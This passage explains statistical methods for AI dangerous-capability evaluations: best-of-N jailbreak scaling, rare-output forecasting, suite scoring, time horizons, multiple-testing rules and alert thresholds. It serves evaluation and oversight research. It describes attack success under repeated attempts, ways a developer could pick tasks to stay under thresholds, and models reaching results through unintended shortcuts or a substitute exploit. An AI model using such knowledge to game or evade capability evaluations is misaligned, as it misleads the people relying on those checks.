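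*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) presents a method for predicting the results of many attempts from the results of a few. It assumes that an attack's success rates on different harmful requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that the model still refuses after *N* attempts then falls roughly in proportion to *N* to the power −α. If α is 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut that share by about two thirds. Attack methods have different values of α, so the method that does best with one attempt may not do best with a thousand.

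### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release, while users send billions afterwards, so a later prompt might produce a dangerous answer even if no test prompt does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of unusually large observations, to estimate how bad the worst prompt will be.

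Jones and colleagues start from the *elicitation probability* of each prompt, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the dangerous behavior. These probabilities are useful even when every answer in the test was harmless, because they distinguish a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance from one with a 1 in a million chance. They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, when ψ is high, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in *n* will exceed is then −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and reversing the transformation turns it back into a probability.

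For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 for the worst prompt in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for the worst prompt in 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by 0.75. If this pattern continues, the exponents for the worst prompt in 10,000, 100,000 and one million will be −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27. The worst prompt in a million would then produce the dangerous answer about 5% of the time.

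Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large.

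They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is dangerous. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a dangerous answer, because many small probabilities add up. If one dangerous answer is enough to cause the harm, the worst prompt's chance of producing one is therefore an incomplete measure of risk.

The method assumes that later prompts will resemble the test prompts, but real attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how much this can matter. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. A test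 set can easily miss a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest, and extrapolating from the common prompts will not reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14 to 60, but mainly in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world.

Other researchers make rare outputs more common during the test and then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful output about 95% of the time.

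Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare, severe results in stages. At each stage, they keep the most severe fraction of the results, generate prompts similar to those that produced them, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth, four stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals. But it uses artificial prompts, so Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often something will happen in real use. They also tested it only on answers that were too long or repetitive, which are much easier to score than dangerous help.

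All these methods are better suited to short answers than to long hacking tasks. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without generating it, but that shortcut isn't available for an attack with dozens of steps and many possible routes. The evaluator has to run the attack, often only ten or twenty times. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 98% chance of failing all sixteen runs of a test.

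## Combining tasks of different difficulty into a suite score

Most evaluations mix easy tasks with hard ones, so the share that a model solves depends on the mix as well as on the model. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real phones, databases and other systems, according to Irregular, which built it. It solved 63% of those rated Easy, but OpenAI reports that it solved none of the seven rated Elite, the hardest tier. If the set had 100 more Easy challenges and Astra solved 63% of those too, its score would be 46%. If the set instead had 100 more Elite challenges and Astra failed them all, its score would be 26%. If the threshold were 40%, the extra Easy challenges would move Astra from below it to above it.

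### Influencing the verdict by choosing tasks

Suppose a developer wants its model to stay below a threshold. Under an averaging rule, the developer can add tasks the model fails or drop tasks it solves. Under an all-of-n rule, adding one impossible task is enough. Under an any-of-n rule, adding tasks doesn't help, so the developer would have to remove the tasks the model solves or never run them.

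A critic who wants the model to cross the threshold can do the opposite, and under an any-of-n rule needs only one task that is easy enough. A quantile rule that requires "at least half of the tasks" can be diluted like an average, while one that requires "at least three tasks" can only become easier to meet as the suite grows.

An any-of-n rule therefore makes sense when outside testers can add tasks and the developer cannot quietly remove them. But someone must check that success on each task is evidence of danger, because one badly designed task could determine the result.

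The mix of tasks can also change for good reasons. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) writes that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. Evaluators also retire tasks that every new model solves. Both practices lower a given model's average score, so if the threshold stays at the same percentage, each update makes it harder to cross.

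One remedy is to run an older model on the new tasks and move the mark by the change in its score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%), but in the later comparison with Astra, it solved 34 of 226 (15%). The set had grown, but that may not be the only reason for the higher score. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that challenges can become easier as security flaws become public, or harder as companies repair them. It therefore advises comparing models only on the same version of the set and at the same time.

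### Capability levels from a difficulty curve

Irregular has a method that depends less on the mix of easy and hard tasks. It groups tasks by difficulty and plots the share of successful attempts at each level as a curve, which usually starts near 100% and falls toward zero. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. That difficulty is the model's capability level, which the evaluator can compare with the level a threat requires.

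For example, suppose a model succeeds in 95%, 80%, 45%, 20% and 3% of attempts at five levels of difficulty, with the same number of tasks at each level. A straight line between the last two points crosses 10% at about 4.6, which is the model's capability level. If the evaluator doubles the number of tasks at level 1, the model's average rises from 49% to 56%, but its capability level stays at 4.6. The result still depends on which tasks are chosen for each level and how tasks are assigned to levels. Evaluators should fix these assignments before testing, because they could otherwise lower a model's capability level by reclassifying hard tasks as easy after the model solves them.

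The FrontierCyber results show some limits of the method:

| Tier | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

With a cut of 10%, both models reach the Hard tier and get the same capability level, although Astra's success rate there is more than twice Sol's. With a cut of 20%, Astra still reaches Hard, but Sol doesn't even reach Easy. Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information.

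The method also assumes that success never rises with difficulty, but both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. With a 35% cutoff, Astra passes Easy, fails Medium and passes Hard. An evaluator could stop at the first failure and call Astra an Easy-level model, or take the highest tier passed and call it a Hard-level one. Irregular describes a model's capability as the highest level it can reach, which is better for avoiding misses. FrontierCyber's tiers are only predictions of difficulty, made before any model has tried the challenges, so a model's failure at Medium does not invalidate its successes at Hard.

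The zero at the Elite tier is weak evidence. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each Elite challenge, it would still fail all seven about 48% of the time. An evaluator would need to see the model fail 29 out of 29 such challenges to have 95% confidence that its success rate was below 10%. The top tier often matters most for a threshold, so it should not have the fewest tasks.

### Time horizons

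METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Models usually finish much faster than humans.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from one second to about 30 hours, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

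P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Solving this for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

*h*ₚ = *h* × 2^(ln(1/*p* − 1) / β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.8 per doubling, which means doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.2. For a success rate of 80%, ln(1/0.8 − 1) is −1.39, and dividing by 0.8 gives −1.73. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.73 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 4.8 hours. By the same calculation, the 10% horizon is 2.75 doublings longer than 16 hours, or about 107 hours.

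The result depends heavily on the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope in the original tests at roughly 0.6. With that slope, the 80% horizon would be 3.2 hours and the 10% horizon 203 hours. METR also can't check the 10% figures, because none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours.

A time horizon depends less directly on the mix of tasks than an average does, because the curve takes each task's length into account. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. But in an analysis of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell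 from 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because of a few research tasks on which the model did especially well. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found seven faulty tasks, and removing them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The fitted curve can also be a poor match for the results closest to the horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical commentary, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The commentary objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from as few as 14 tasks.

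A model's 50% horizon can fall even when the model gets better. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve fall gently, and without them it fell more steeply.

A 50% time horizon taken from a fitted curve has a serious flaw as a threshold rule, because it can fall when a model gets better at some tasks. A developer could lower it by training its model to stop making trivial mistakes, whereas better results on individual tasks can never lower a mean, minimum, maximum or quantile. An evaluator who uses a fitted curve should therefore also look at the raw success rate on long tasks, which such training would not lower.

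### Which success rate suits which threat

As with repeated attempts at one task, a low success rate such as 10% suits threats that allow many tries, while a high rate suits operations that one failure would expose. METR writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

The choice can change which model looks more dangerous. The table compares two hypothetical models.

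| Success rate | Model C (slope 0.8) | Model D (slope 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 12 hours |
| 10% | 107 hours | 31 hours |

Model C is more worrying if the attacker can keep trying, and model D if the operation must work the first time.

METR's data may not support such fine distinctions. When METR tested different curves on tasks left out of the fit, curves with the same slope for every model predicted best. If all models share a slope, the model with the longest 50% horizon also has the longest horizon at 10% and 80%. The choice of success rate then matters only because the mark in hours must be set to match it. With a slope of 0.8, a mark of 16 hours at 50% equals one of 4.8 hours at 80%. A developer that switched to the 80% horizon but kept the 16-hour mark would not count the threshold as crossed until the model's 50% horizon reached 53 hours.

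Evaluators should be especially wary of horizons at very high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. Almost none of these tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length. Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve could double the 80% horizon for recent models, while lowering the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

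A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can choose among many targets may therefore do much better than 50% by sticking to the kinds the model can handle, while an attacker with one particular target may gain little from retrying.

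### Capability indexes and narrow abilities

Calculating a time horizon requires human completion times. *Item response theory*, which test designers developed for exams, instead estimates difficulty from the results. If strong students often fail a question, it is hard, and a student who answers it correctly gets more credit for ability. Test designers can therefore compare students who took different exams.

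The research organization Epoch AI uses this approach in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three values together from the scores of many models. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

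The formula shows why the same percentage can mean different things on different tests. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI). A model should therefore reach 80% on ARC-AGI at an ECI of about 152, but on WeirdML only at about 163. A developer that required 80% on both would be setting two quite different thresholds.

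Unlike a plain average, the ECI does not rise just because someone adds an easy benchmark, since the formula already predicts that a capable model will do well on it. But it still averages across areas, so weak results in other areas can hide a strong result in a dangerous one.

Suppose a model takes 20 benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. It scores 38% on 19 of them, as expected for a model with an ECI of 150. On the last, a test of hacking, it scores 90%, which by itself would imply a capability of 177. A simple fit to all 20 scores gives an ECI of about 151. The model's 27-point lead in hacking, which is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, therefore raises its ECI by only about one point.

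Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their field. It also publishes indexes for single areas. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the cyber version adds 34 of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of this index and put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Some people had thought it was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many older tests.

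Even the cyber index covers some abilities much better than others. Most of its benchmarks measured how well a model exploits a known flaw, and Epoch AI found no suitable public test of how well a model finds flaws in source code. This is another reason to score each ability separately before combining the scores along each attack route.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that the distance between two ECI scores depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so a gain of five points need not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The order of models is more reliable. This objection matters little for deciding whether a model is above a mark, which requires only the order, but it matters more for safety margins, such as a rule to retest any model within five points of the mark.

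### What a single evaluation can hide

ExploitBench, one of the newer tests that showed Mythos Preview's lead, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each flaw has 16 *flags*, or signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt earns the last flag, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, OpenAI counts the different flags earned across all five attempts and divides by 16. It then averages the scores over the 41 flaws.

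This scoring applies an any-of-n rule to attempts and an averaging rule to flaws. Because it pools flags across attempts, a model can score higher than its best single attempt. If one attempt earns three flags and another earns two different ones, the model gets five. Epoch AI averages over attempts when it uses ExploitBench, so the same model can have two quite different scores on the same test.

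Astra scored 100% under OpenAI's rule, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. That does not show that it can exploit these flaws reliably, because a model that succeeded in only 60% of attempts at each flaw would get full credit on about 99% of them. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra could not exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different one and used that instead.

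Partial credit also has the same drawback as averaging the number of attack steps completed. A model that earns 8 of 16 flags on every flaw scores about the same as one that takes full control in half the cases and makes no progress in the others. ExploitGym, a similar test that OpenAI also uses, avoids this by giving no credit for partial progress. SRE-Bench is stricter within each task, counting it as solved only if the model meets all six objectives.

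An average can also combine different kinds of target. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. Astra solved 10 of them, or 45%. It solved four of the five involving runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of the 14 involving parsers (software that reads files), and one of the three involving proxies (software that controls network traffic). If the threshold were 50%, Astra would be below it overall but well above it on runtimes. If the test had contained 14 runtime challenges and five parser challenges, Astra's overall score would have been about 64% at the same success rates.

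The runtime score matters most if breaking one runtime is enough to cause harm. In OpenAI's systems it is not, because an attacker would also have to get through the other layers of protection around the runtimes. The sample is also small. If Astra's 10 successes had fallen at random among the 22 targets, they would have included at least four of the five runtimes about 11% of the time. The result is a good reason to test more runtimes, but not strong evidence that Astra is better at attacking them than at attacking parsers.

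## Combining several evaluations into one verdict

A suite usually contains several evaluations, and their results can disagree. Suppose a developer has five evaluations of the same ability, such as lateral movement. On each one, 10% of dangerous models score below the mark (misses) and 10% of harmless models score above it (false alarms), and the errors are independent. The developer treats the threshold as crossed if a model scores above the mark on at least *k* of the five evaluations.

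If *f* is the false alarm rate of each of *n* evaluations, the chance that a harmless model gets at least *k* results above the mark is

P(false alarm) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *f*ʲ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

A miss happens when a dangerous model scores below the mark on at least *n* − *k* + 1 evaluations, so the same formula gives the probability of a miss.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
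|---|---|---|
| Any-of-5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring two results instead of one removes four fifths of the false alarms, and the rule still misses only about one dangerous model in 2,000. The majority rule, 3-of-5, has the fewest total errors if dangerous and harmless models are equally common, but a developer may prefer a different rule if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

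Averaging does even better than voting here. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed and equally large in all five evaluations, comparing the average score with the average mark produces each type of error 0.21% of the time. A vote discards information, because a score just above the mark counts the same as one far above it. But a vote is safer if one of the evaluations may be badly broken, since a single absurd score can greatly shift an average but can change only one vote.

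### When the evaluations share their errors

The table assumes that the errors are independent, which is rarely true of five evaluations run by the same team. Poor prompts and tools will make all five scores too low, and the model may score too high on all five if it saw similar problems in training.

Suppose that half the time the five evaluations all give the same result, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Each evaluation still misses 10% of dangerous models and falsely flags 10% of the others. But the any-of-5 rule now misses 5% of dangerous models, 5,000 times as many as before, while its false alarms fall from 41% to 25%. Under the majority rule, both error rates rise from 0.86% to 5.4%. Adding more evaluations of the same kind could not bring either rate below 5%, because the shared errors would remain.

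Even if the five results coincide in this way only one time in twenty, the any-of-5 rule misses 0.5% of dangerous models instead of 0.001%. A developer should therefore not trust very small error rates that come from multiplying the individual rates together. An evaluation by an outside team with its own tools may reduce misses more than several additional evaluations by the same team.

### When the evaluations measure different abilities

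The majority rule works badly if each of the five evaluations measures a different ability. Suppose any one ability is enough to cause harm, and a model has exactly one. The 3-of-5 rule catches this model only if at least two of the other four evaluations give false alarms, or at least three if the evaluation of the real ability misses it. The chance of this is 0.9 × 5.2% + 0.1 × 0.4%, or about 5%, so the rule misses the model about 95% of the time.

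If the attack instead requires all five abilities, the 3-of-5 rule can overestimate the danger. A model with only four of them cannot carry out the attack, but the rule puts it over the threshold about 95% of the time.

The rules that fit these threats do better but still make many errors. When any one ability is enough for the attack, the any-of-5 rule misses only 6.6% of models with exactly one ability but falsely flags 41% of models with none. When the attack requires all five abilities, the all-of-5 rule falsely flags only 6.6% of models with four but misses 41% of models with all five.

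The solution is to measure each ability more accurately before combining the results. If the developer runs five independent evaluations of each ability and takes the majority result, the error rate for each ability falls to 0.86%. The any-of-5 rule across abilities then flags 4.2% of models with no dangerous ability, instead of 41%. This takes 25 evaluations, but if the noise comes mainly from having too few tasks, adding tasks to the original five evaluations could have a similar effect.

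### Which claim needs proof

Statisticians distinguish these two situations by their *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. In a *union-intersection test*, the null hypothesis is that several statements are all true, for example that the model has none of five dangerous abilities. Evidence against any one statement is enough to reject it. In an *intersection-union test*, the null hypothesis is that at least one of several statements is true, for example that the model lacks at least one of the five abilities. The tester can reject it only with evidence against every statement.

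A union-intersection test needs a *multiplicity correction*, a stricter standard for each result, because every added test is another chance of a false alarm. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 10% across five evaluations, the developer would allow each one only a 2% chance.

An intersection-union test needs no such correction. If the model lacks one of the five abilities, the tester can conclude that it has all five only by wrongly finding that it has the missing one. If each evaluation has at most a 10% chance of such an error, so does the whole test, however many evaluations there are and however closely their errors are related.

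Whether a developer needs a correction therefore depends on both the threat and the claim:

| | Claim: the model is dangerous | Claim: the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one ability is enough for harm | One score clearly above its mark; correction needed | Every score clearly below its mark; no correction |
| Harm requires every ability | Every score clearly above its mark; no correction | One score clearly below its mark; correction needed |

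In the top row, "dangerous if any score is above its mark" and "safe only if every score is below its mark" are the same rule. The burden of proof affects where the developer sets the marks. If a model counts as safe until proven dangerous, the developer raises the marks to prevent false alarms. If it counts as dangerous until proven safe, the developer lowers them to avoid missing dangerous models.

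If the developer applies the correction to the wrong claim, it can miss many more dangerous models. With normally distributed noise, cutting each evaluation's false alarms from 10% to 2% raises its misses from 10% to about 31%. The any-of-5 rule would then miss a model with exactly one dangerous ability 28% of the time, up from 6.6%. A developer whose main concern is catastrophe should have a good reason before accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

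Requiring proof of safety can cause many harmless models to fail. Suppose the developer lowers each mark until a dangerous model has only a 2.5% chance of scoring below it. A harmless model would score below any one mark 73% of the time, but below all five only 20% of the time. Better measurement would reduce this problem. If each evaluation had four times as many tasks and this halved the noise, a harmless model would score below all five marks more than 99% of the time.

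Developers already use the stricter burden of proof in some cases. OpenAI began adding safeguards for Astra when it could not rule out the Critical threshold. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google describes a label for cases where it cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, and commits to mitigations for those models. Anthropic has used separate "rule-in" and "rule-out" marks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A model between the two marks can be judged "undecided", but the developer must still say what happens to it.

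### How drug regulators handle the problem

Drug trials have the same structure, because most measure a drug's effect in several ways, called *endpoints*. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies seeking approval, distinguishes trials in which success on any endpoint is enough from trials that must succeed on all of them.

A burn treatment might close wounds faster or reduce scarring, and either effect alone could justify approval. A trial that tests both needs a correction, because each endpoint adds another chance of wrongly finding a benefit. If that chance is 2.5% per endpoint, the chance of at least one such error is about 7% with three independent endpoints and 22% with ten. The increase is usually smaller when the endpoints are correlated.

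One approach to migraine trials requires a drug to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Such a trial needs no correction for multiple testing, but it is more likely to miss a drug that works. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting each effect has only a 64% chance of detecting both, if the two are independent. Some people have suggested relaxing the standard of proof for each endpoint to compensate, but the FDA rejects this and recommends a larger trial instead.

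The FDA also accepts rules that resemble requirement sets. Under one scoring system for rheumatoid arthritis, a patient counts as better only after improving in two particular aspects of the disease and in at least three of five others. According to the guidance, whether such a combination is appropriate generally depends on medical rather than statistical considerations.

A company can also avoid the correction by merging several outcomes into one endpoint, such as the first heart attack, stroke or death. But the merged result can be misleading if most of the benefit is in the least important outcome, so the FDA wants to see the results for each outcome as well. Developers who report an average over several evaluations should also report the result of each one.

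A drug company must prove that its drug works, so a false positive favors the company. An AI developer usually wants to show that its model is *not* dangerous, so failing to detect a dangerous ability favors the developer. The closest match to a drug application is therefore a claim of safety. If any one of several abilities could cause harm, the developer must show that the model lacks all of them, just as the migraine drug must relieve both symptoms. The FDA's guidance also warns that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true, since the trial may have been too small. Likewise, a model's failure on a few tasks does not show that it lacks the ability being tested.

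### Why the best score is usually too high

Evaluators often try several *elicitation setups* (combinations of prompts, tools and settings) and report the best result. Suppose they try ten setups, each with a true success rate of 30%, and run each one ten times. The best score will be about 53% on average, and at least 50% about four times in five, because the evaluators are picking the luckiest of ten equally good setups.

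This bias grows with the number of setups and shrinks with the number of runs per setup. The best score would average about 68% with 100 setups and ten runs each, but about 37% with ten setups and 100 runs each. The same bias makes the maximum of several noisy evaluations too high.

To fix this, evaluators can use the first runs only to choose a setup, then run the winner again and report only the new results. On average, the new score will equal that setup's true rate, which is 30% in this example. With 50 new runs, the score will usually be within 13 percentage points of the true rate. If the evaluators tuned the setup to particular tasks, they also need new tasks, because repeating the old ones would not show whether the setup works on others.

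The setup that scores highest in the first round may also not be the best one. If nine setups have a true rate of 30% and one has a true rate of 60%, the better setup will have the sole top score only about 57% of the time after ten runs each. Rerunning the top three or four setups is therefore worthwhile. Choosing the highest of the new scores reintroduces some bias, but much less than before, because each score is now based on more runs.

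None of this applies when the goal is to measure the best of several attempts. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It ran each task 24 times for up to two hours, repeatedly drew 16 of the runs at random, and recorded the best score in each draw. This estimates what the model could achieve with 16 tries and 32 hours in total. Google used the mean for one task because the model cannot see its own score on that task and so could not know which try to submit.

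Weak elicitation causes the opposite bias. Suppose a determined attacker could find a setup with a 70% success rate, but the evaluators' ten setups all have a rate of 30%. Their best score of 53% overstates the rate of the setup that produced it but is still below the 70% the attacker could reach. Fresh runs would bring the estimate down to 30%, even further from 70%.

The luckiest score is a poor safety margin because its upward bias depends on how many setups and runs the evaluators chose, not on how much better an attacker could do. A team that ran more attempts would get a smaller margin. It is better to remove the bias and add an explicit allowance for stronger elicitation. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company does in its tests, and that evaluations must therefore be conservative. It makes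 an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

### Alert thresholds

A developer can also use two stages: a quick set of evaluations with a low mark, and a fuller assessment of any model that exceeds it. The model counts as over the threshold only if both stages find that it is. If the errors are independent,

P(false alarm) = *f*₁ × *f*₂

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)

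where *f* and *b* are the false alarm and miss rates of each stage. This is an all-of-2 rule, so the first mark must be low enough to let very few dangerous models through. Lowering the mark on an evaluation with 10% of each error can reduce its misses to 1% while raising its false alarms to 40%. If the second stage has 5% of each error, the two together have 2% false alarms and 6% misses. The developer also saves the cost of a full assessment for 60% of harmless models.

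Google DeepMind's low mark, the *alert threshold*, is meant to flag a model when a Critical Capability Level might be reached before the next assessment, so it has to allow for progress as well as noise. If scores on an evaluation rise by five points a month and assessments are four months apart, the alert threshold should be at least 20 points below the critical score. After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response.

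Gemini 3 Pro went through both stages for cybersecurity. In the first, Google gave it 12 hard challenges, each testing a single step such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. It solved 11, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. It solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

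The order makes sense because the first set tests separate skills and the second tests whether the model can combine them. Google also made the first stage easy to trigger by running between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge and counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. But zero out of 13 is weak evidence, as is Astra's zero out of seven at FrontierCyber's Elite tier. With 95% confidence, zero out of 13 rules out only success rates above about 21%. Google described these results as preliminary and kept its cyber mitigations in place as a precaution.

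Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. If every new model triggers an alert, the first stage no longer filters anything, and the decision depends entirely on the second. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations can also make people lose trust and ignore a real danger when it comes.

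Google DeepMind's framework lets the company raise an alert threshold after an alert if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This keeps the first stage useful, but it also lets the company raise the threshold in response to a score above it. The alert has also become less mechanical. An earlier version of the framework attached a specific alert threshold to a set of evaluations, while version 3.1 allows the threshold to draw on expert assessments and other information.

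Version 3.1's Tracked Capability Levels are lower capability thresholds with their own proportionate mitigations, whereas an alert leads to more analysis. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for loss of control. For cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, it uses only critical levels.

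### Fixing the rule in advance

A developer who chooses *k* after seeing the results can often choose the verdict. In the example with five independent evaluations of one ability, 41% of models, dangerous or harmless, get at least one result on each side of the mark, so the developer can reach either verdict by changing *k*. A developer who always picks the most convenient *k* is in effect using the all-of-5 rule and will miss 41% of dangerous models, whatever rule it reports. In one OpenAI verdict on biology, three of four results were above the mark, which would cross the threshold under a majority rule but not under an all-of-4 rule.

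Besides fixing *k*, the developer should write down which evaluations count, the mark for each, the number of attempts, how the attempts become a score, and what to do about broken tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google counted those two because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. This was the cautious choice, but a developer with no rule for shortcuts could just as easily have reported nine.

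In drug trials, the FDA expects companies to specify all endpoints and analyses beforehand, and not to change the plan once they know which patients received the drug. AI developers can't follow this practice completely, because they see scores throughout training and often learn during testing that an evaluation is faulty. But if they change the rule for reaching a verdict, they can wait until the next model to apply it, or report the verdict under both the old rule and the new one.

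Google's CBRN verdicts show why it would help to report results under both the old and new standards when a framework changes. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, though later analysis found that it had not. Google then revised its framework to focus on the additional real-world harm expected from a model, rather than mainly on the model's capabilities. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. Readers cannot tell from the new verdict alone whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old alert. The change may have made little practical difference, since Google kept its mitigations in place, and the new standard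 may well be a better measure of danger.

### Retiring saturated evaluations

An evaluation is *saturated* when new models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Replacing saturated evaluations can reverse a verdict even if the rule and the model stay the same. Suppose a developer uses a 3-of-5 rule, and a model is over the threshold because it scores above the mark on three saturated evaluations and below it on two newer ones. If the developer replaces the three saturated evaluations with harder ones that the model fails, the count drops to zero and the model is no longer over the threshold.

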